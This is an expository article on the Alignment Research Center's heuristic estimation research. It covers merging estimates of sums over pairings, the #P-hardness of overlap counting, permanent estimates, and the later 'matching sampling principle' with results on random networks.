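Call the three terms for $n = 4$ $A$, $B$ and $C$, so that $Y = A + B + C$. Suppose one argument computes $A + B$ and another computes $B + C$. Adding the two results would count $B$ twice.

Linear regression avoids this. Each predictor contains two pairings and they share one, so the equations for the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are

$$2\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 2, \qquad \beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2.$$

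Both weights are 2/3, and the merged estimate is $(2A + 4B + 2C)/3$. Its error is $(A - B + C)/3$. To check accuracy, multiply this error by each predictor and use the fact that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are uncorrelated with mean square 1. With $A + B$ the average is $(1 - 1)/3 = 0$, and with $B + C$ it is $(-1 + 1)/3 = 0$. With the merged estimate itself it is $(2 - 4 + 2)/9 = 0$. The regression also does better than the obvious alternatives:

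| Estimate | Error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $A + B$ alone | $C$ | 1 |
| both added: $A + 2B + C$ | $-B$ | 1 |
| both averaged: $(A + 2B + C)/2$ | $(A + C)/2$ | 1/2 |
| regression: $(2A + 4B + 2C)/3$ | $(A - B + C)/3$ | 1/3 |

The calculation never used the values of $A$, $B$ and $C$, only the number of pairings in each set and the number they share. In general, if $S$ has $s$ pairings, $T$ has $t$ and they share $r$, the weights are

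$$\beta_S = \frac{t(s - r)}{st - r^2}, \qquad \beta_T = \frac{s(t - r)}{st - r^2}.$$

If the sets share no elements, both weights are 1 and the sums add. If $S$ lies inside $T$, the weight of $S$ is 0. For pairing structures, $s$ and $t$ are easy to count, so whether the weights are easy to compute depends on $r$.

### Why the overlap is hard to count

Christiano and colleagues prove that computing $r$ for two pairing structures is #P-hard. They convert any logic formula of a standard type into two pairing structures whose overlap equals the formula's number of solutions.

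The formula is a list of clauses such as "$x$ is true or $y$ is false or $z$ is true", each of which requires at least one of its three conditions to hold. A solution assigns true or false to every variable so that all the clauses are satisfied. Deciding whether a solution exists is called 3-SAT, and counting the solutions is called #3SAT.

For each of the three places in each clause, the construction uses four numbers, two on the left and two on the right, so a formula with $k$ clauses needs $12k$ numbers. Joining each left number to the right number opposite it means "false", and joining them crosswise means "true".

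One pairing structure encodes assignments. A variable may appear in several clauses, and this structure makes the variable's switches either all straight or all crossed. With $v$ variables, the structure contains exactly $2^v$ pairings, one for each assignment.

The other structure encodes ways to satisfy the clauses. The three switches of a clause have eight possible settings, and seven of them satisfy it. This structure allows any of those seven for each clause, so it contains $7^k$ pairings. It doesn't require a variable to have the same value in different clauses.

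A pairing that belongs to both structures gives every variable a single value and satisfies every clause, so it is a solution. Every solution also gives such a pairing. For example, for the formula with the two clauses "$x$ or $y$ or $z$" and "not $x$ or $y$ or $z$", the assignment structure has 8 pairings and the clause structure has 49. They share 6, because the formula is true exactly when $y$ or $z$ is true.

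Both structures are short, with lengths proportional to the number of clauses, so a fast method for counting overlaps would be a fast method for #3SAT. Avoiding the count and finding the regression weights some other way would not help, because the weights reveal the overlap. The first regression equation is $s\beta_S + r\beta_T = s$, which gives $r = s(1 - \beta_S)/\beta_T$. In the example, the weights are about 0.275 for the assignment structure and 0.966 for the clause structure, and the formula returns 6. (If $\beta_T$ is 0, then $T$ lies inside $S$ and the overlap is $t$.)

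### Merges that are not weighted sums

The theorem covers only linear merges, those of the form $\beta_S X_S + \beta_T X_T$. Another possible merge is the sum of all terms in either set, with each counted once. For $n = 4$ this is $A + B + C$, which is exactly right. In general its error contains only terms in neither set, so it is accurate for both predictors and for itself. But it is no easier to compute, because setting every covariance to 1 turns it into the number of pairings in $S$ or $T$, which is $s + t - r$, from which $r$ can again be calculated.

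Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other merge works either. Under their Conjecture 4.10, no polynomial-time algorithm can take two pairing structures and produce an efficiently computable estimator that is accurate for the constant 1, for both partial sums and for itself. Under the stronger Conjecture 4.11, no polynomial-time heuristic estimator is both self-accurate and accurate for every partial sum that comes from a pairing structure.

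A heuristic estimator differs in that it receives arguments, which could include advice on how to merge a predictor with others. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would help, because the estimator would seem to need advice about every pair of predictors, and each argument comes with only one predictor.

Neither conjecture appears to have a published proof or refutation. An unconditional proof of either would settle a famous open question by showing that #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. If they did, an estimator could compute the hafnian exactly, and the exact value has no error, so it is accurate for every predictor. A more realistic goal would be a proof that assumes no such algorithms exist.

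In October 2026, AI models made progress on the counting problem behind the theorem. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that counts a formula's solutions in subexponential time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. OpenAI published another such algorithm the same month. The two algorithms refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

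The barrier to merging still stands, because #P-hardness concerns polynomial time and does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). For $v$ variables, the running time of Anthropic's algorithm is bounded by $2^{O(v \log\log v/\sqrt{\log v})}$, far larger than any polynomial. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) argues that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible, namely that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time $2^{v^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. If that hypothesis holds, counting overlaps would be about as slow, because the reduction uses only twelve numbers per clause.

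The new algorithms also make no difference on formulas of practical size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's main algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm would start to beat the best older methods for general 3-SAT only at around $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables.

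### Approximate merging

Exact accuracy may be too much to ask for, so Christiano and colleagues also define an approximate version. An estimator $f$ is $(\varepsilon, X)$-accurate if

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_D[(Y - f)X]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_D[X^2]\,\mathbb{E}_D[f^2].$$

The best correction to $f$ that uses $X$ is still a multiple of $X$, and the inequality requires the correction's typical size (its root mean square) to be at most $\varepsilon$ times that of $f$. If $X$ is the only predictor, $f$ can satisfy this definition by being enormous random noise, because the right-hand side is then so large that the inequality holds for almost any $X$. Christiano and colleagues rule this out by also requiring approximate self-accuracy, which noise fails because its error is almost exactly $-f$.

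The algorithm approximates the overlaps by drawing random pairings from the smaller of two structures and checking whether the larger one contains them. Both steps are fast. For example, at a union the algorithm picks one side with a probability proportional to the number of pairings there. In the two-clause example, about three quarters of the assignments drawn would be in the clause structure, which gives an overlap of about 6. Averaging $X_S X_T$ over random matrices instead would take far too many samples. For $n = 40$, the square of a single term averages 1 and has a variance of $3^{20} - 1$, or about 3.5 billion.

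Sampling would usually miss a single solution among $2^{100}$ assignments, so it does not solve #3SAT. This often doesn't matter for merging, because an overlap that small has almost no effect on the best weights.

After enough samples, the algorithm carries out linear regression using the estimated overlaps. Christiano and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the result is approximately accurate for the constant 1, for all the partial sums and for itself. For $m$ predictors, the expected number of samples is at most of order

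$$\frac{m^2\,(m^2 + \ln(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2 \sigma^4}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between each pair of predictors. $\sigma$ is near zero when some weighted combination of the predictors almost cancels out. For two predictors with correlation $\rho \geq 0$, $\sigma$ is $1 - \rho$, so it is 1/2 in the $n = 4$ example.

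The fourth power comes from two steps. Finding the weights requires inverting the correlation matrix, and an error of size $\Delta$ in the matrix can become an error of about $\Delta/\sigma^2$ in its inverse, so the matrix has to be accurate to within a constant multiple of $\sigma^2$. Sampling error shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of samples, so that accuracy takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\sigma^4$, or 16 times as many when $\sigma$ is halved.

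This is a problem because $\sigma$ can be exponentially small. Suppose one predictor sums the 59,049 terms described above for $n = 40$, and another sums all but one of them. Their correlation is about $1 - 1/118{,}000$, so $1/\sigma^4$ is about $2 \times 10^{20}$. It is also hard to tell in advance whether $\sigma$ will be this small, because $\sigma$ is hard to approximate. The algorithm therefore estimates $\sigma$ as it runs and continues until it has enough samples.

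The delay is unnecessary in this case because the larger sum alone is already an exact merge. The more serious difficulty arises with many predictors, when the best estimate may depend on small differences between them. The exact regression weights can then be exponentially large in $m$, with large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel.

Ridge regression is the standard remedy for unstable weights. It minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights. Christiano and colleagues believe it would give approximate accuracy for every predictor in a time that does not depend on $\sigma$, but they expect it to lose self-accuracy.

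With exact accuracy, self-accuracy comes free for a weighted sum of the predictors: if the error is uncorrelated with each of them, it is uncorrelated with the sum. Ridge regression leaves a small correlation with each. If the predictors are rescaled to have mean square 1, the average of the error times predictor $i$ is $\lambda\beta_i$. The average of the error times the whole estimate $f = \sum_i \beta_i X_i$ is therefore

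$$\mathbb{E}_D[(Y - f)f] = \lambda \sum_i \beta_i^2.$$

All the terms on the right are positive, so their sum can be large compared with the average of $f^2$ when the contributions to $f$ nearly cancel. In that case, $f$ is not approximately self-accurate.

The paper left open whether another algorithm can approximately merge partial sums for any value of $\sigma$. In its post, the Alignment Research Center wrote that it was confident that the most straightforward approaches fail, but not that the task is impossible. Christiano and colleagues thought that any successful algorithm was unlikely to be simple, even though the problem is. They also left open a harder version in which pairing structures can combine overlapping sets, so the estimator must merge at every union inside a structure as well as between structures.

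## Estimating a matrix permanent, and how ARC's question changed

In the product problem, the weights for merging two estimates were too hard to compute. Christiano and colleagues also tried a problem where the weights are easy to write down, but the merged estimate could be clearly unreasonable, and they saw no natural way to correct it.

The task is to estimate the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix $A$. Pick one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiply them together. The permanent is the sum of these products over all $n!$ ways of picking:

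$$\text{perm}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} A_{i,\sigma(i)},$$

where $\sigma(i)$ is the column picked in row $i$. The determinant adds up the same products with minus signs on half of them, and it is easy to compute. Computing the permanent is #P-hard even when every entry is 0 or 1.

The permanent can be approximated efficiently for some matrices, although the Alignment Research Center wrote in its post that it cannot be. The paper's hardness result for approximation applies to positive semidefinite matrices (those that can be covariance matrices), for which getting within even an exponentially large factor of the permanent is NP-hard. For matrices with no negative entries, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a randomized polynomial-time algorithm in 2004 that approximates the permanent as closely as desired. The algorithm relies on random sampling, so it does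 not provide a way to combine arguments.

### Three estimates and two ways to merge them

The permanent is $n!$ times the average product over all ways of picking. Each of the three estimates comes from applying the presumption of independence to this average.

The *row-sum estimate* treats the columns picked in different rows as independent, ignoring the rule that they must differ. The average of the product then becomes the product of the row averages:

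$$E_{\text{row}} = \frac{n!}{n^n} \prod_{i} (\text{sum of row } i).$$

The *column-sum estimate* $E_{\text{col}}$ does the same with columns in place of rows. The *matrix-sum estimate* ignores both restrictions and treats the $n$ entries as random draws from the whole matrix:

$$E_{\text{ms}} = \frac{n!}{n^{2n}}\,(\text{sum of all entries})^n.$$

To measure accuracy, Christiano and colleagues draw every entry of $A$ independently from the standard normal distribution. Over these matrices, the row-sum estimate is accurate for the constant 1, for itself and for $E_{\text{ms}}$. It is accurate for these because it equals the average permanent of all the matrices made by shuffling the entries within each row, which makes it the best possible estimate for someone who knows the entries in each row but not their order. The same holds for the column-sum estimate, with the entries shuffled within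 each column.

Linear regression merges the three. For 3 × 3 matrices, solving the equations for the weights gives

$$\frac{41\,(E_{\text{row}} + E_{\text{col}}) - 14\,E_{\text{ms}}}{47}.$$

The last weight is negative because the row-sum and column-sum estimates each already include the right amount of $E_{\text{ms}}$, so adding them counts it twice.

A matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s has a permanent of 0. Its row-sum and column-sum estimates are also 0 because some rows and columns contain only 0s. The matrix-sum estimate is 6/729, or about 0.008, so the merged estimate is about −0.0025, even though a matrix with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

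ARC never expected estimates to be reasonable by default, so it did not mind the negative estimate itself. But someone who notices the problem should be able to add the argument that a matrix without negative entries never has a negative permanent, and get back a nonnegative estimate that still combines the other three. Christiano and colleagues found no natural way to do this without losing accuracy. An estimator might satisfy all the equations by returning the same constant for every matrix without negative entries and using adjusted regression weights for the rest, but it would then ignore the three estimates on the very matrices the new argument covers.

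These matrices do have a natural merge, which multiplies the estimates instead of adding them. The matrix-sum estimate overlooks the rule that the entries must come from different rows. Multiplying it by $E_{\text{row}}/E_{\text{ms}}$ corrects for this, and multiplying by $E_{\text{col}}/E_{\text{ms}}$ makes the same correction for columns. The result is

$$\frac{E_{\text{row}} \cdot E_{\text{col}}}{E_{\text{ms}}}.$$

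For matrices of 0s and 1s, this too follows from a presumption of independence. Suppose $n$ entries are drawn at random and all of them are 1s. The ratio is correct if the event that they are all in different rows is independent of the event that they are all in different columns.

Four 3 × 3 matrices show how the two merges behave:

| Matrix | Permanent | $E_{\text{row}}$ and $E_{\text{col}}$ (equal here) | $E_{\text{ms}}$ | Regression merge | Ratio merge |
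|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one 1, eight 0s | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | −0.0025 | 0 |
| rows 111, 110, 100 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 1 |
| all 1s | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8.68 | 6 |
| 1s on the diagonal only | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

On the matrix of all 1s, the three estimates agree on the correct value, but the regression still gives 8.68. The ratio does better on the first three matrices. It is far too low on the last, because 1s in different rows of that matrix are always in different columns too, so the two events are not independent.

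But the ratio fails the accuracy test and is not even right on average. Over the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of 0s and 1s, the permanent averages 0.5 and the ratio averages 0.41 (taking it as 0 for the matrix of all 0s). The test cannot be applied over normally distributed matrices, because the ratio is undefined when the entries add up to 0, as they can. Christiano and colleagues tried a variant whose matrix-sum estimate draws $n$ different entries, and it came closer to self-accuracy but did not reach it. The accuracy test checks whether adding a multiple of some predictor would improve an estimate, which suits sums better than products.

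### Why ARC rejected accuracy

Christiano and colleagues thought perhaps the greatest limitation of accuracy was that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. The matrix of all 1s also illustrates this problem. The weights 41/47 and −14/47 are best for matrices whose entries are positive and negative equally often, but a distribution over positive matrices would give different weights. Someone with a single matrix and a few arguments about it has no obvious reason to prefer either distribution, and ARC wanted an estimator that works from a state of knowledge, without a distribution.

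This and the hardness of merging partial sums led them to reject accuracy as a replacement for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. They still believed that a good estimator should satisfy some formal version of the principle of unpredictable errors, but they had no version they were happy to propose.

They also pointed out that a good rule for merging would not be enough. Suppose $Y$ is a sum of many terms, and someone supplies an argument that computes all the positive terms and none of the negative ones. An estimator that accepted this cherry-picked argument without correction would return far too high a number. Either the estimator has to detect the selection, or there has to be a separate measure of an argument's quality. One candidate was surprise accounting, which penalises an argument for every computation it contains. A bad argument could still produce a wrong estimate, but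 using this measure to search for arguments would favour short explanations over long partial calculations.

By the time the paper appeared, ARC was mostly working on *activation modelling*, in which the explanation of a neural network is a statistical model of its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer on the way to an output. A crude version fits a normal distribution to each layer in turn and uses it to answer questions about the network's behaviour. ARC thought that a real explanation would need a much richer class of models. It hoped to train them with a loss function that rewarded consistency between the models of neighbouring layers and success in explaining the behaviour of interest. Christiano and colleagues presented this as another perspective on heuristic explanation. In practice, it replaced a collection of separate arguments, which an estimator has to merge, with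 one model that improves through training.

### A new standard: doing as well as sampling

In November 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Competing with sampling*, which acknowledged that ARC's earlier work had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. The new benchmark was random sampling. Averaging a network's output over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs gives an estimate of its average output with an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the output's variance. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that an estimate deduced from the network's structure can be at least as accurate with about the same amount of computation.

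The full statement concerns a network $M_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, with two inputs: a context $c$ and an ordinary input $x$. The conjecture is that every network architecture has an estimator $G$, and every choice of $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ no longer than a constant multiple of $\theta$, such that three things hold for every $\varepsilon$:

- $G$ takes at most about as long as running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
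- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no worse than that of sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

- $G$ is mechanistic.

The context prevents cheating. Without it, $\pi$ could just contain the network's average output, and $G$ could copy it. A short explanation cannot list the answers for every possible context.

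ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that the estimator never assumes that the parts it has not examined resemble the parts it has. In the digit sum, suppose someone has computed only the sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$, which is 5. If they treated it as a sample, they would estimate the total at 20 × 5 = 100. The mechanistic estimate is still 90.5. Hilton presents the principle in *Low probability estimation* as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability, though this third condition is still informal.

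Like accuracy, the new test averages over random instances, but it measures something different. Accuracy requires the error to be uncorrelated with certain predictors, however large it is. The matching sampling principle limits the size of the error, and the limit tightens as the estimator gets more time. A small error also brings approximate accuracy with it, because for any predictor $X$ the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

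$$\big(\mathbb{E}[(Y - f)X]\big)^2 \le \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[X^2\big].$$

An estimator with a small enough average squared error is therefore nearly accurate for all predictors at once, and nobody has to work out how the predictors overlap.

The distribution still covers the contexts and inputs, but the parameters, which hold whatever the network has learned, can now be anything. The arguments have changed more, since $G$ now receives a single explanation and no rule governs what happens when another one arrives. ARC is also content for $G$ to rely on the explanation without checking it. In the version of the principle meant for practical use, a second algorithm runs alongside the network's training and builds the explanation $\pi$ as it goes, taking about as long as the training.

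### Results on random networks and random products

ARC started with networks that have random weights. In May 2026, its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported an algorithm for estimating a network's average output when the inputs are normally distributed. The algorithm beats sampling on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of layered neural network, if the layers are wide enough.

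The method, cumulant propagation, comes from the 2022 paper. Cumulants are statistics that include means, variances, covariances and higher-order versions that describe how three or more quantities vary together. The algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the input, works out approximately what they become after the first layer, drops the terms that matter too little to justify the computation, and repeats this for each later layer, without ever running the network on an input.

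For a network with layers of width $n$ and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough relative to the width, ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $n$ less. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, ARC's best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations.

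The advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much computation as $N$ samples require, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities as low as $1/(100N)$ to within 30%. ARC also trained a small network to imitate a larger one by minimizing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them, which worked, but no better than ordinary training.

The algorithms save arithmetic operations, but they often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimized them for the hardware. They also scale worse with the number of layers. Most importantly, they rely on the weights being random. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants that the algorithm would normally drop may be the ones that matter, and an explanation $\pi$ would have to include them. ARC later launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random networks,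 according to ARC's blog.

The permanent came up again in a second set of results from May 2026. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers averages of a product of many random factors, such as the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula, where each clause contributes a factor of 1 or 0. ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the running product after each step, keeping the parts most likely to affect the final average. For random logic formulas and for the volume where random half-spaces overlap, the method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. For permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s, it is still further behind sampling.

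ARC had listed permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s among its successes in 2025, but the 2026 notes call that case trivial because the terms are uncorrelated. Each of the $n!$ products in the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix is 1 or −1, and the quantity to estimate is their average. Over random matrices, the mean square of this average is $1/n!$, which is therefore the mean squared error of an estimator that always returns 0. Averaging a random sample of $N$ products gives a mean squared error of about $1/N$, which is worse until $N$ reaches about $n!$.

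The terms in the sum over pairings are also uncorrelated, so the same calculation applies. Always returning 0 is good enough when the alternative is to sample random pairings, so the estimator doesn't need a way to merge two partial sums. On problems like this, an estimator can match sampling without using any arguments.

None of these results uses arguments in the original sense. A network with random weights has no learned structure to point out, so $\pi$ is empty.

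### What is left of heuristic estimation

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of the programme from June 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer describes the matching sampling principle as a descendant of heuristic estimation. The resemblance is clear, since many of ARC's algorithms still build an estimate from terms presumed to be uncorrelated. When the terms turn out to be correlated, ARC still expects that some argument explains why, and that an estimator could take this argument as advice.

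It is much less clear how to write such advice. ARC's best guess is that it should be a compressed description of the network, but Winer says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. ARC has mostly set aside for now mechanistic anomaly detection, the most developed application in the 2024 paper. Nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer does not know how it would work.

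David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written some of the most detailed criticism of the programme, in posts about its obstacles that ARC shared on its own blog. He doubts that ARC can create a formal language for heuristic arguments, because mathematicians have used such arguments for a very long time and nobody has produced one. ARC assumes that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than its statement. The Hadamard conjecture is hard to reconcile with this assumption. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4 there is a square matrix of that size, made up of 1s and −1s, whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but when Matolcsi was at ARC, nobody there could find a simple argument for it.

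Matolcsi also asked what an explanation of limited length should cover. A network learns a great many facts, and ARC had no rule for deciding which ones to include arguments for. In 2026 Christiano answered by giving the estimator an explicit computing budget $m$, writing it as $G_m(X \mid \pi)$. The explanation then describes the structure of the network as a whole, and the estimator computes the unstructured details as $m$ grows, so nobody has to rank the facts. This answer applies most clearly to networks doing purely computational tasks. A network trained on real data also depends on facts about the world that cannot be deduced from its weights, and ARC has spent little time on this problem.

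A former ARC intern raised a more basic objection, that proof and statistical reasoning are separate and no single formalism was likely to cover both. The intern later withdrew much of this after thinking about Boolean circuits. Suppose one bit of a circuit's output is always 0. The reason may be statistical. If the bit depends on only three input bits, for example, it has a 1 in 256 chance of being 0 for all eight combinations. Or the reason may be logical, if the circuit is built to output 0 whenever a certain theorem holds. A full account of circuits' behaviour needs both kinds of reason, which is a point in favour of an estimator that respects proofs and also presumes independence.

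Some true statements have no proof, and cryptography can hide why a circuit behaves as it does from anyone who sees only the finished circuit. Winer accepts that if a network's weights were scrambled in this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. Partly for this reason, ARC wants to build the explanation during training, while the network's structure is still forming.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi puts the chance close to zero.
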